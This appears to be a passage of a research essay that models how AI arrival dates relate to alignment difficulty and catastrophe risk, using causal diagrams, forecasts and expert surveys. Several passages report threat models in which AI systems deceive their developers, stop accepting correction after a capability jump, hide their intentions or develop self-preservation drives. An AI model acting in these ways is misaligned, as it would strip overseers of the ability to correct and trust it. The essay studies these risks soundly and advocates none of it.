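In the base numbers, short timelines add 20 percentage points to the probability of catastrophe if alignment is hard and only 5 if it isn't. Someone who comes to expect shorter timelines should therefore raise her estimate of catastrophe much more if she thinks alignment is hard than if she thinks it is easy.

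Mixing up the two kinds of difficulty leads to double counting. Suppose the friend learns that timelines are short and raises D from 0.40 to 0.60, reasoning that there is now less time to solve the problem. He then calculates C from the table's row for short timelines and gets 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.34. The correct answer is still 0.26, because that row already accounts for the lack of time and raising D counts it again.

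### Fewer warnings and less preparation

In an online discussion of a draft report that put the existential risk from power-seeking AI by 2070 at 5%, one critic objected that the estimate was too low given how soon such systems might arrive. He put the chance that people could build them by 2035 at about 60% and expected the report's author to grant at least 10%. If they came that soon, he thought, the chance of catastrophe would be about 50%. His own figures give a risk of about 30% by 2035. Even the 10% figure gives 5% by then, which equals the report's estimate for the whole period to 2070 and leaves no room for added risk in the last 35 years.

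The critic conceded that timelines don't affect whether the systems try to deceive people or are willing to disempower humanity, but he argued that they do affect warnings and preparation. If AI arrived early, he expected few warning shots (failures serious enough to frighten people but not catastrophic), and he was inclined to expect none. Overseers would have less time to study their systems, and respected people would have less time to start taking the danger seriously. Institutions would be about as competent as they were during the Covid pandemic, when he thought they did poorly. Even if warnings came, he expected people to respond with quick patches and a partisan quarrel. He also thought that AI would improve faster after an early arrival, but that argument depends on takeoff speed, another variable that may affect both timelines and risk.

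He concedes that short timelines aren't evidence about deception, so he has to drop the base diagram's arrow from S to D, at least for the part of D that concerns deception. If S affected both the arrival date and the systems' tendency to deceive, short timelines would be evidence about deception for anyone unsure of S. He keeps the arrows from S to T, from T to C and from D to C. With D at 0.5 whether or not scaling suffices, the probability of catastrophe is 0.30 if timelines are short and 0.175 if they are long. The whole 12.5-point gap then comes from the direct effect of time.

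The report's author replied that he expected warning shots whether the systems arrived before or after 2035. He also thought alignment might turn out not to be very hard by the time anyone could build the systems, and that ordinary testing would expose many problems before deployment. If warnings come whenever the systems arrive, and people respond to them, an early date adds less risk. The two men therefore disagreed about the size of the direct effect as well as about D.

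Forethought thinks AI takeover is probably less likely if timelines are longer, because the world would have more time to prepare and because it expects later takeoffs to be slower. Its *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, which it calls a rough research note, compares worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. In the 2027 world, most governments and industries have barely adopted AI, the United States government has made no major investment in safety research, and no binding international agreement covers transformative AI. The later dates give the safety field longer to grow and allow eight to eighteen more years of work in fields such as mathematics, philosophy and cybersecurity, possibly with help from AI systems of roughly today's level.

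But Forethought also gives a reason for the opposite conclusion. The current paradigm may be unusually safe because its models learn from human text, and superintelligent AI is more likely to come from that paradigm if it comes soon. Short timelines are therefore evidence for the safer kind of system. This connection through S works against the direct effect, which Forethought judges to be stronger.

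### Work that more people cannot speed up

An online post, *a note about differential technological development*, uses a toy model to argue that adding researchers can only partly make up for having fewer years. In the model, aligning an advanced AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be split into pieces that take five years each, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The remaining 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 consecutive years. Researchers can work on all four at the same time, but adding people would not finish any of them sooner.

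If advanced AI is 26 years away, the long pieces, which take 25 years, will be done with a year to spare. Now suppose a method could complete all 900 person-years of divisible work at once but would also bring advanced AI two years closer. Alignment would fail even though the method supplies nine tenths of the labour, because only 24 years would be left for the long pieces. The post uses the model to argue against researchers who defend work that makes AI more capable on the grounds that it helps alignment even more.

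The lost years matter so much only because they fall at the threshold. In the same model, bringing the arrival forward from 40 years to 30 does no harm, and bringing it forward from 20 to 10 makes no difference because 20 years was already too little time for the researchers. For someone who doesn't know how long the slow work takes, the risk rises a little with every lost year instead of jumping at a single point.

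*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) gives a slope of this kind. It puts the risk at 50% if superintelligent AI had arrived in 2022 and assumes that each further year of alignment research removes about one percentage point, so the problem takes about fifty years to solve. The paper calls both figures very uncertain. The toy model would produce the same line for someone who thinks there is an even chance that no slow work remains, and that otherwise every duration up to fifty years is equally likely. Someone confident that the slow work takes between 20 and 30 years would see very little benefit in delaying the arrival from five years away to ten.

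Commenters on *a note about differential technological development* questioned how much of the work has to happen in sequence. One pointed out that the note's examples come from mathematics and theory, whereas engineering goes much faster when many people work on it, as in wartime. The reply was that alignment isn't yet an engineering problem, because nobody knows how to do it even in principle, and that large teams become useful once somebody has found the right framework. Another commenter thought practical know-how might be enough. If researchers can align systems of about human ability, those systems could help align the next ones, and the slow theoretical work might never become the bottleneck.

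A third commenter suggested counting the years between when people understand roughly what advanced AI will look like and when it becomes strongly superhuman, rather than all the years before arrival. He guessed that each doubling of this interval would be worth 0.5 to 1% of the value of the future. Someone replied that the interval is probably negative, because people will build superintelligence before they understand it. If the third commenter is right, T is only a rough proxy for the time that matters, and ten extra years followed by the same hurried final stage would help much less than the toy model implies.

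### Forecasts of risk by arrival date

In September 2022 the forecaster Eli Lifland noticed that surveys had asked about AI timelines and AI risk but, as far as he knew, never about how one varies with the other. In *Forecasting thread*, Lifland (2022) gave his own figures for how risk varies with the arrival date of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and invited other people to add theirs.

| Arrival of AGI | Probability of this period | Risk of existential catastrophe |
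|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 1% | 65% |
| 2025 to 2030 | 8% | 60% |
| 2030 to 2040 | 28% | 55% |
| 2040 to 2060 | 25% | 50% |
| After 2060 | 38% | 45% |

Multiplying each period's risk by that period's probability and adding the results gives an overall risk of 50.45%. The figures are old, and the first period has passed, but we can still use them to see how much timelines mattered to someone who believed in the direct effect. Even if Lifland had become certain that AGI would arrive between 2025 and 2030, a period to which he gave a probability of only 8%, his estimate of the overall risk would have risen by less than 10 percentage points, to 60%. Moving 20 percentage points of probability from the last period to 2025–2030 would have raised it by only 3 percentage points.

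His reasons explain why the slope is so gentle. He divided the worlds that avoid catastrophe into those where alignment isn't very hard (10%), those where hard technical work solves it with little help from governance (20%), and those where technical work succeeds because governments and companies also slow down (20%). Extra years hardly matter in the first group. He thought they mattered most in the second, though he wasn't sure how much, since a later arrival might leave less time to work with powerful systems. He guessed that they would help slightly in the third, but he wasn't certain they would help at all, because the leading developers might by then have no interest in alignment.

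Lifland's thread led to a set of questions on the forecasting site Metaculus, *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend on its arrival time?* (2022). In November 2025 the page showed a risk of 50% for arrival before 2025, 50% for 2025 to 2029, 28% for the 2030s, 16% for 2040 to 2059 and 15% for the rest of the century. These are apparently the crowd's combined figures, though the site labelled the column as an individual's prediction. The questions stay open until 2125, so most forecasters can't expect anyone to score their answers.

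The Metaculus figures imply that timelines matter much more than Lifland thought. Combined with his probabilities for when AGI will arrive, they give an overall risk of about 22%, which would rise to 50% if AGI were certain to arrive in the late 2020s. From the middle of that period to the mid-2030s, each year of later arrival lowers the risk by roughly 3 percentage points, compared with about two thirds of a point in Lifland's estimates over the same stretch. The 2022 paper's slope was one point a year. After 2060 the Metaculus curve is almost flat. Someone who trusts it should therefore change their risk estimate a lot if news moves their AGI forecast from the 2030s to the 2020s, and hardly at all if it moves from 2080 to 2055.

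### Observing short timelines and bringing them about

Such a table gives the risk in worlds where AGI happens to arrive at a certain time, and those worlds may differ in other ways too. If the risk is 50% for arrival in the late 2020s and 28% for the 2030s, a policy that delayed AGI by several years would not necessarily reduce the risk by 22 percentage points.

The worked example shows the difference. Suppose the reader learns that timelines are short but doesn't learn why. Her credence in S rises from 0.5 to 0.8, as before. If scaling suffices, short timelines give a 0.26 probability of catastrophe, and if it doesn't, they give 0.34. Her new credence in C is

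0.8 × 0.26 + 0.2 × 0.34 = 0.276.

If she learns that timelines are long, her credence in S falls to 0.2. The corresponding probabilities of catastrophe are 0.15 and 0.20, so her credence in C becomes

0.2 × 0.15 + 0.8 × 0.20 = 0.190.

Now suppose that somebody brings about short timelines, for instance by paying for so much computing power that transformative AI is certain to arrive within ten years whether or not present methods suffice. The payment doesn't make it any more likely that scaling suffices. To represent this kind of intervention, we delete the arrow from S to T, set T to the chosen value and leave every other table alone. Pearl writes the result as P(C | do(T)), to distinguish it from the ordinary conditional probability P(C | T). The reader's credence in S stays at 0.5, and the probability of catastrophe is

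0.5 × 0.26 + 0.5 × 0.34 = 0.300.

If somebody brings about long timelines instead, it is 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.175.

Both calculations average the same probabilities of catastrophe and differ only in the weights. In symbols,

P(C | T) = P(C | T, S) × P(S | T) + P(C | T, not-S) × P(not-S | T),

P(C | do(T)) = P(C | T, S) × P(S) + P(C | T, not-S) × P(not-S).

Bringing about short timelines rather than long ones raises the risk by 12.5 points, but the observed difference in risk between worlds with short and long timelines is only 8.6 points. Scaling suffices in most of the worlds with short timelines, and the reader thinks alignment is easier in those worlds. Most of the worlds with long timelines have a new paradigm that she thinks is harder to align. The shared cause therefore makes early arrival look safer than it is and late arrival look more dangerous, so the observed difference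 understates the effect of timelines by almost a third.

If the reader instead thinks deep learning is especially hard to align and swaps the two values for D, short timelines are evidence of harder alignment. The observed gap then grows to 16.4 points, while the effect of time itself is still 12.5 points. The last row of the table below removes the arrow from T to C, so catastrophe has a probability of 0.4 if alignment is hard and 0.1 if it isn't, regardless of the date.

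| | Short observed | Long observed | Short brought about | Long brought about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 0.276 | 0.190 | 0.300 | 0.175 |
| D values swapped | 0.324 | 0.160 | 0.300 | 0.175 |
| D values swapped, no effect of time | 0.268 | 0.232 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

In all three rows, the observed risk is lower when the arrival date is later. But a delay would not change the risk in the last row, and in the first it would reduce the risk by more than the difference between the observed figures. If a forecaster published any of these pairs of figures, readers could not work out from them alone how much a delay would help. They would also need to know what she thinks about S and how it affects alignment.

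Lifland seems to have overlooked this difference. He reasoned about what extending timelines would do in each group of worlds, then translated his answers into risks conditional on the arrival date. The two are equivalent if nothing influences both the date and the risk. The critic of the draft report can treat them as equivalent with respect to deception because he dropped the arrow from S to D, and his figures of 0.30 and 0.175 are for intervention. People who share Forethought's view that the current paradigm may be unusually safe cannot treat them as equivalent. They should expect a delay to help more than they would infer from their own table of risks by date, provided that the same kind of AI arrives later. If the delay gives a new paradigm time to replace the current one, it also changes D, and part of the benefit disappears.

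Actual delays may also change other things. *"Slower tech development" can be about ordering, gradualness, or distance from now* points out that people who want slower progress may want a technology to arrive later, to develop more gradually, or to come after another technology that makes it safer. A law could achieve one of these without the others. A ban on large training runs but not chip production would postpone advanced AI while cheap hardware accumulated. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* warns that this hardware overhang would let more organisations build dangerous systems, including some too poor to employ a safety team, and make it harder for them to coordinate. A war during the delay could also wreck cooperation between the leading countries.

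Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, models delay as a choice, so he needs interventional probabilities. He assumes that the risk at launch falls steadily as safety work advances, and weighs this reduction against the deaths from disease and ageing that superintelligence might have prevented. If only the interests of people now alive count, he finds the longest waits worthwhile when safety improves at an intermediate to slow rate. A short wait is enough if safety improves very fast, and waiting gains little if it hardly improves. For many settings of the model, he recommends moving quickly to the point where the technology exists and then pausing briefly before full deployment, when researchers have the actual system to study. He also warns that badly implemented pauses could do more harm than good.

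In the base example, a delay that turned short timelines into long ones would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 12.5 points if it changed nothing else. The delay would increase the risk overall if its side effects, such as an overhang or a less careful developer taking the lead, added more than 12.5 points.

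## The view that other shared causes remain once scaling is settled

A person can be certain that scaling suffices (S) and still be unsure about other things that affect both timelines and alignment, such as whether AI will improve smoothly or in jumps, or how much progress a year of research produces. On this view, S is one of several shared causes, so settling it removes one connection between short timelines (T) and hard alignment (D) and leaves the others in place.

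Let R be a second shared cause, with arrows to T and D. Even if she is certain about S, the fork T ← R → D stays open, so by d-separation she must also know R before T and D become independent. She would also have to know any third shared cause.

The friend who is certain of S gives short timelines a probability of 0.8 and hard alignment 0.4. Suppose he gives R a probability of 0.5. He gives short timelines 0.9 if R is true and 0.7 if it is false, and hard alignment 0.6 if R is true and 0.2 if it is false. These figures average to 0.8 and 0.4, so adding R to the diagram leaves both estimates unchanged, but it changes how he should react to news about timelines. In the base diagram, he left D at 0.40 whatever he learned about T. Now, if he learns that timelines are short, his credence in R rises from 0.5 to 0.56 and his credence in D rises to 0.425. If he learns that timelines are long, R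 falls to 0.25 and D to 0.30. If he learns that R is true, his credence in D rises to 0.6, and further news about timelines doesn't change it.

An ordinary benchmark result still gives him no reason to change his credence in D, because the only arrow into E comes from S. But if a result is also evidence about R, and is twice as probable when R is true as when it is false, it raises his credence in R to two thirds and his credence in D to 0.47, even though he was already certain about scaling. Anyone who claims that a result should alarm even people who are sure of S therefore has to name another shared cause, like R, and explain why the result is evidence about it.

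### A sudden jump in capability

An online post about AI governance sorts the possibilities by how hard alignment is. Ordinary training might produce systems with acceptable goals by default. Alignment might instead take work but be achievable with methods that developers can find, which researchers call prosaic alignment. Or it might require a mathematical proof of safety, which nobody can currently supply. The post treats this scale as independent of takeoff speed and timing, so a position on one scale can't be inferred from a position on another. It then combines each level of difficulty with a fast and a slow takeoff, and argues that governance can help even if takeoff is fast, though more of the work has to be done before takeoff.

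A commenter replied that the scales are correlated. Part of the argument concerned lost preparation time, which affects only practical difficulty, but the rest concerned D. Yudkowsky and other pessimists expect AI systems to reach a core of general intelligence suddenly and then apply their abilities far outside the situations they were trained on. Whatever had kept the systems willing to accept correction would then fail. The systems would probably start deceiving their developers at once, with no intermediate stage to study. Extra years before the jump would help little, because the systems that researchers most need to study would not exist yet. If progress is gradual, developers have more reason to trust methods that work on today's systems.

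Several alignment methods do depend on small steps in capability. *takes on takeoff* points out that having one AI supervise a slightly smarter one won't work if the jump between them is big. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* makes a similar point about using each generation of models to align the next, and adds that continuity helps even if takeoff is fairly fast. The commenter also saw a chicken-and-egg problem here, since AI good enough to help with alignment research might appear only after the jump, when it is too late to use it.

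The post's author answered with counterexamples. AI might quickly reach human level and free people from most work, and then deep learning might stop improving. A new approach found years later could lead to either a fast or a slow takeoff. Or rising costs might make progress very slow until AI reaches human level, after which self-improvement could be almost immediate or still very slow. These cases refute the commenter's claim that an early arrival implies a fast takeoff, but a correlation can hold despite such exceptions, and the author agreed that the variables go together in many possible worlds. The post's argument requires only that each combination is possible, not that the variables are independent.

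The commenter also conceded some of the argument and was unsure how close the correlation is. Someone could expect a jump and still think prosaic alignment will work, if AI from before the jump can do much of the research. Gradual progress also doesn't guarantee that old methods will keep working. In a separate discussion, one participant accepted that the path from MuZero, a game-playing program, to large language models might count as continuous, but thought continuous change could still produce systems that differ in important ways.

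A jump can connect T with D only if it also has an arrow to T, and the case for that arrow is weaker. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* argues that longer timelines generally mean a slower takeoff, because a later arrival implies a more gradual climb from today's capabilities. But *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* recommends the opposite combination, an early arrival followed by a slow takeoff. If a jump affects takeoff speed and alignment but not the arrival date, it is not a shared cause of T and D. Someone certain of S could then ignore news about timelines when estimating D, but not news about takeoff.

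People use human evolution as evidence for both a fast takeoff and hard alignment. Human abilities grew very quickly by evolutionary standards, so AI's might too. As people became more intelligent, they also stopped acting as if they aimed to have as many descendants as possible, which natural selection had favoured. AI systems might likewise abandon the goals they were trained on. The commenter took the use of one analogy for both claims as a sign that they are linked.

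Two diagrams are consistent with that. In one, a jump in ability makes old goals break down, in AI as in humans, so an arrow runs from the jump to D. In the other, the shared cause is whether evolution is a good guide to AI training. Someone who decides that it is a poor guide should lower both estimates. If she then learns that takeoff will be fast, she has no reason to raise D, because she has already settled the question that connected the two. Some critics of the analogy deny that human evolution is evidence of misaligned AI but still consider a fast takeoff possible.

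### A shared effect that resembles a shared cause

*Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* connects timelines and alignment with the balance between attack and defence, meaning how easy it is to cause destruction with widely available AI compared with preventing it. The article argues that hard alignment favours attackers, because it makes reliable defensive systems harder to build and misaligned systems more of a threat. Short timelines also favour attackers, because a single group can attack as soon as the technology is ready, whereas a whole society has to adopt a defence before it works well.

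The article's reasons imply that T and D both affect the balance, which makes it a collider rather than another shared cause, even though it is correlated with both. Holding it fixed, as a forecaster would a shared cause, creates a connection between T and D instead of removing one.

Suppose attackers have the advantage with probability 0.9 if timelines are short and alignment is hard, 0.6 if only one of these is true, and 0.2 if neither is. The friend is certain of S and uses the base diagram, so T and D start out independent, at 0.8 and 0.4. If he learns that attackers have the advantage, his credence in D rises to 0.52. If he then learns that timelines are short, it falls slightly to 0.50. If he instead learns that they are long, it rises to 0.67, because short timelines can no longer explain the attackers' advantage and hard alignment becomes a more likely explanation. T and D are therefore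 negatively related once the balance is fixed, not independent, and someone who took this as evidence of how they are related in general would get the sign wrong.

Part of the balance does not depend on either variable. Sammy Martin, one of the article's authors, has also written about an intrinsic balance in fields such as biotechnology and cybersecurity. He thinks this intrinsic balance may be the most important influence on how hard it is to protect the world with AI, and that it is extremely difficult to predict. In a diagram, it would add to the uncertainty about C without connecting T and D.

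### How much progress research labour buys

A second candidate for R gives the opposite sign. *The title is reasonable* (Raemon, 2025) defends the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. In the comments, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected that developers will probably have huge amounts of AI labour to use for alignment before anyone builds superintelligence. Another commenter thought developers were very unlikely to get that much work out of their systems without first slowing down. Greenblatt then tried to estimate whether alignment could keep pace with capabilities if a company spent only 5% of its resources on alignment.

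Greenblatt started with AI just capable enough to take over all safety research from people. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* describes the hope behind such plans, which is that the first systems wouldn't have to be perfectly aligned because part of their job would be to improve their own alignment and judgement. Greenblatt doubted that companies would get this far. Given how he expected them to allocate their efforts, he put the chance of failure at about 70%, though he later called one of the inputs too pessimistic. He then assumed success and asked whether the systems could keep their successors aligned with 5% of the company's resources while the other 95% went into making AI more capable.

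As a rough rule, he supposed that the systems would need to do 20 consecutive years of alignment work, with more than 100,000 copies working in parallel, before AI became three standard deviations more capable than they were. At 40 times human speed, that work would take half a calendar year. He thought AI was about 65% likely to improve that much within half a year, which would leave too little time if the systems themselves didn't improve. But they would also become faster and more capable. Allowing for that, he thought they would have enough time if the improvement took longer than about 0.05 years, or 18 days. He guessed that the chance of success at this stage was about 80%, and he described the modelling as badly oversimplified.

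Lifland, whose forecasts of risk by arrival date appeared earlier, replied that the two sides of this race probably aren't independent. If capabilities research has diminishing returns, alignment research probably does too. As Greenblatt spelled out the argument, a slow takeoff suggests that each unit of research labour produces little progress in capabilities. A likely reason is that small experiments and theory are poor guides to what happens at full scale, and alignment researchers would face the same obstacle. Alignment should therefore be harder if takeoff is slow than if it is fast. Greenblatt mostly agreed, and said that the correlation "isn't accounted for at all in my analysis".

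Difficulty here means the amount of labour alignment requires, not the time available for it, so this is a claim about D. The same cause plausibly affects T, since unproductive research would also delay transformative AI. Let R now be the claim that research labour produces a lot of progress. The friend's numbers are the same as before, except that the two for D are swapped, so hard alignment has a probability of 0.2 if R is true and 0.6 if it is false. His probability for D again starts at 0.40. News of short timelines now lowers it to 0.375, and news of long timelines raises it to 0.50. Both versions of the friend are certain that scaling suffices, but the same news moves their estimates of D in opposite directions.

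Greenblatt also gave a reason to expect the opposite sign. If intelligence has a small, simple core that researchers can find largely from first principles, takeoff could be fast, and he thought alignment would be harder. This resembles the pessimists' argument about a sudden jump, so his two considerations roughly reproduce the disagreement between the two candidates for R.

The strength of Lifland's correlation depends on how similar alignment research is to capabilities research. Greenblatt supposed, for the sake of argument, a 10% chance that only alignment research would go badly wrong and a 10% chance that only capabilities research would. Rohin Shah, another researcher, thought a 20% chance of exactly one failing was very high, because he saw no important structural difference between the two. He argued that by that stage capabilities research would also involve tasks whose results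 are hard to check. Greenblatt replied that alignment researchers have to study systems that may be hiding their intentions, which makes it harder to learn from experiments. Soares doubted that large amounts of weaker AI labour would solve alignment. If he is right, alignment could remain hard however productive capabilities research is, and the shared cause has much less effect on D.

### When two shared causes cancel

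Both causes may be real, in which case they push the correlation between T and D in opposite directions. Someone who sees no overall correlation might then wrongly conclude that S was the only shared cause. Suppose the friend considers the four combinations below equally probable, given that scaling suffices.

| | Short timelines | Hard alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Jump, productive research | 0.95 | 0.40 |
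| Jump, unproductive research | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| No jump, productive research | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| No jump, unproductive research | 0.65 | 0.40 |

The averages are again 0.8 and 0.4, and short timelines and hard alignment occur together with probability 0.32, which is 0.8 × 0.4. News about timelines therefore leaves D at 0.40, as it does in the base diagram. But if he becomes convinced that there will be no jump, his credence in D falls to 0.25 and news about timelines affects it. Short timelines lower it to 0.23 and long ones raise it to 0.29, because timelines are evidence about how productive research is.

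Learning about another shared cause can thus make two beliefs more closely connected, so someone who knows S and one other cause is not necessarily nearer to independence than someone who knows only S. d-separation guarantees independence only once she knows all the shared causes. It also can't reveal the cancellation, because that depends on the numbers in the model rather than its arrows.

### Whether the correlation makes estimates more extreme

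Lifland also said that including the correlation should push Greenblatt's probability of success away from one half, upward for an optimist and downward for a pessimist. Greenblatt didn't understand this at first. A slow takeoff makes success more likely and hard alignment makes it less likely, so if they tend to occur together, they partly offset each other and more of the possible worlds end up close to the average. This raises the probability of success if the average world succeeds and lowers it if the average world fails.

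A simple model supports him. Greenblatt's rule compares the labour available before AI becomes too capable with the labour that alignment requires. On a logarithmic scale, that amounts to adding the slowness of takeoff to the ease of alignment and asking whether the total passes a threshold. Let both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of ρ. The standard deviation of the total is √(2 + 2ρ). If the average total is m above the threshold,

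P(success) = Φ(m / √(2 + 2ρ)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a bell-curve variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is below x. In Lifland's version ρ is negative, because slow takeoffs go with alignment that is less easy. With m = 1, a correlation of −0.5 raises the probability of success from 76% to 84%. With m = −1, it lowers it from 24% to 16%. If the average total is exactly at the threshold, success has a probability of 50% whatever the correlation is.

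In the extreme case, suppose that unproductive research doubles both the labour needed to make AI dangerously capable and the labour needed to align it. Research productivity then has no effect on which is achieved first. Someone who knew how the two requirements compared could be confident about the outcome while being completely unsure about R. A shared cause can therefore have a large effect on D and very little effect on C.

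Lifland's claim needs a qualification, which his wording allows for. He was describing the effect of adding the correlation after adding uncertainty about how much labour alignment requires. Greenblatt had used a single figure for that labour, so his estimate included neither the uncertainty nor the correlation.

| What the estimate includes | Average 1 above the threshold | Average 1 below |
|---|---|---|
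| Takeoff uncertain, requirement fixed | 84% | 16% |
| Both uncertain, no correlation | 76% | 24% |
| Both uncertain, correlation −0.5 | 84% | 16% |
| Both uncertain, correlation +0.5 | 72% | 28% |

Adding the uncertainty moves the probability towards one half, and adding a correlation of −0.5 moves it back by the same amount, so Greenblatt's original figure would need no correction in this case. If the requirement is more uncertain than takeoff speed, correcting both omissions makes his estimate less extreme. With a standard deviation of 2 for ease and the same correlation, an optimist's 84% falls to 72%. Greenblatt had earlier mentioned a million systems working for 100 years each, which is fifty times the labour his rule requires, and said the difference was within his margin of error.

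The claim also depends on a slow takeoff being able to make up for difficult alignment. Suppose instead that success requires both a slow enough takeoff and easy enough alignment, with no trade-off between them, and that each condition has a 90% chance of being met. If the conditions are uncorrelated, both hold with probability 81%. A correlation of −0.5 lowers this to about 80%, so even an optimist's estimate moves slightly towards one half. Greenblatt's rule does allow a trade-off, since twice as much time can make up for a requirement twice as large.

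If we apply the simple model to his 80%, with both quantities equally uncertain, the estimate stays at 80% when the correlation is −0.5. It falls to 72% if the two are independent and to 69% if the correlation is +0.5, as it might be if a jump or a simple core of intelligence makes takeoff fast and alignment hard. The choice between the two shared causes therefore changes the estimate by about 11 percentage points, even for someone who has no doubts about scaling.

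## The view that the correlation lies in the forecasters

A sudden jump in capability and productive research are both facts about AI, and either could connect short timelines (T) with hard alignment (D). Someone who doubts both explanations can offer a simpler one. People who work on AI safety have often read the same authors, taken the same courses and become friends, so they may have picked up short timelines and high estimates of risk from the same places. On this view, a correlation between the two estimates is a fact about a community of forecasters, and it gives one person no reason to change her mind about alignment when she changes her mind about timelines.

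### Correlation across people and within one person

The table shows the credences of two invented groups of four people. The last column gives each person's credence that alignment is hard if she learns that timelines are short.

| | Short timelines | Hard alignment | Hard alignment, if timelines are short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1: Ana | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.70 |
| Ben | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| Carla | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.30 |
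| David | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| Group 2: Eva | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.66 |
| Finn | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.46 |
| Grace | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.74 |
| Hugo | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.54 |

In the first group, the two estimates are almost perfectly correlated, yet all four people treat the claims as independent. Ana and Ben might have learned both opinions from one teacher, and Carla and David from another. In the second group, the estimates are uncorrelated, but everyone would raise their estimate of D by 6 to 14 percentage points if they learned that T is true. A survey that asks each person for one figure on timelines and one on alignment would show a strong correlation in the first group, but it would not show that people in the second group treat the claims as linked.

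The two kinds of correlation can have opposite signs. Everyone in a group might think, like the reader in the first version of the worked example, that short timelines are weak evidence that alignment is easier. If the members who think alignment is harder also tend to expect AI sooner, a survey of the group will still find that short timelines correlate with hard alignment.

A correlation across people can still come from S, the claim that scaling suffices. Suppose several people share all the reader's conditional probabilities, in the version where S makes alignment harder, and differ only in their credence in S. Someone who gives S a credence of 0.2 arrives at 0.32 for T and 0.44 for D, while someone who gives it 0.8 arrives at 0.68 for T and 0.56 for D. Both estimates rise with credence in S, so they are correlated across the group for the same reason that they rise together in each member's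 mind. A survey correlation is therefore compatible with both the shared-cause view and the social explanation, and choosing between them requires more information.

### How joining a field distorts the link

Selection can produce a correlation even if forecasters don't influence each other. If expecting AI soon and thinking alignment is hard each make people more likely to join the AI safety field, then membership is a collider, with an arrow from each belief, and a survey of members holds it fixed.

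Suppose that 30% of 10,000 computer scientists expect transformative AI soon, 30% think alignment is hard, and the two opinions are independent. The table shows who joins the field under two invented rules. Under the first, either belief is enough to motivate people, so 10% of those with at least one belief join, compared with 1% of the rest. Under the second, the beliefs motivate people mainly when held together, so 40% of those with both join, 5% of those with only one, and 1% of those with neither.

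| | Everyone | Members, either belief is enough | Members, beliefs work in combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI soon and alignment hard | 900 | 90 | 360 |
| AI soon only | 2,100 | 210 | 105 |
| Alignment hard only | 2,100 | 210 | 105 |
| Neither | 4,900 | 49 | 49 |

Under the first rule, only 30% of the members who expect AI soon think alignment is hard, compared with 81% of the other members. Someone who doesn't expect AI soon usually needed the other motive to join. Under the second rule the figures are 77% and 68%, so the correlation is positive. In general, selection leaves two independent beliefs independent only if

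j(both) × j(neither) = j(soon only) × j(hard only),

where j is the share of each group that joins. If the left side is smaller, the correlation among members is negative, and if it is larger, the correlation is positive. Nobody knows these shares for the real field, so even the direction of the distortion is uncertain.

Selection also changes the averages, even if no member has reasoned badly. Under the first rule, 54% of members think alignment is hard, compared with 30% of all the computer scientists.

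### Surveys of safety leaders and AI researchers

In February 2026, the organisers of an invitation-only meeting on existential risk surveyed the attendees, most of them prominent in AI safety, and 59 agreed to have their answers published. The median estimate of the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, the mean was 34%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%. The survey defined AGI as AI able to automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, and the median year by which respondents gave it a 50% chance of arriving was 2033.

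The correlation between the year respondents expected AGI and their risk estimate was −0.25, so people who expected AGI earlier tended to give a higher risk. The relationship is weak, with differences in timelines accounting for about 6% of the variation in risk estimates. With 59 respondents, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.48 to just above zero. The spread of the dates suggests a standard deviation of roughly four years, and if that is right, expecting AGI one year earlier went with a risk estimate about 1.5 percentage points higher.

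That slope falls between Lifland's and the steeper one on Metaculus. Lifland's figures show how one person's risk estimate depends on the arrival date, whereas the 2026 slope compares different people and could be exactly the same even if no respondent would change her estimate on learning the date.

Several readers objected to the sample. One pointed out that people who think AGI is far away have less reason to become AI safety leaders, and that people who worry mainly about present-day harms often call themselves AI ethicists and wouldn't attend such a meeting. Another said that the organisers had invited people partly because they agreed with the ideas of one circle, which he thought represented perhaps 30% of thinking about AI safety and existential risk. He added that widely read memos sent round before the meeting had promoted one of the priorities that respondents then endorsed. An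 organiser replied that many respondents had probably answered before reading the memos. The memos matter more for the questions about priorities than for the correlation between timelines and risk, which is more likely to be distorted by who enters the field and who gets invited. All 59 median dates also fell between 2027 and 2045, so the survey tells us nothing about people who expect AGI in 2080.

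*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) sampled more widely. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The 111 who responded rated nine statements on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The survey defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

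Field found two clusters of opinion. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn them off if they misbehave, and that people generally overstate catastrophic risks. Those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced AIs to develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and wanted technical researchers to be concerned about catastrophe. The clusters overlapped on some points, since 77% of all respondents agreed that researchers should be concerned.

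Three of the statements are close to the variables in the base diagram. The table shows the average ratings by profession.

| | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Existing ML paradigms can produce AGI" | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about" | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated" | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

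Safety researchers were more confident than the others in existing methods, expected AGI sooner and took the risks more seriously. One would expect this pattern if S drives the other two opinions, but also if people who hold all three opinions become safety researchers. Very few safety researchers rated the statements, apparently only seven, since all nine of their averages are multiples of one seventh. Most of them came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge, which also supported Field's research.

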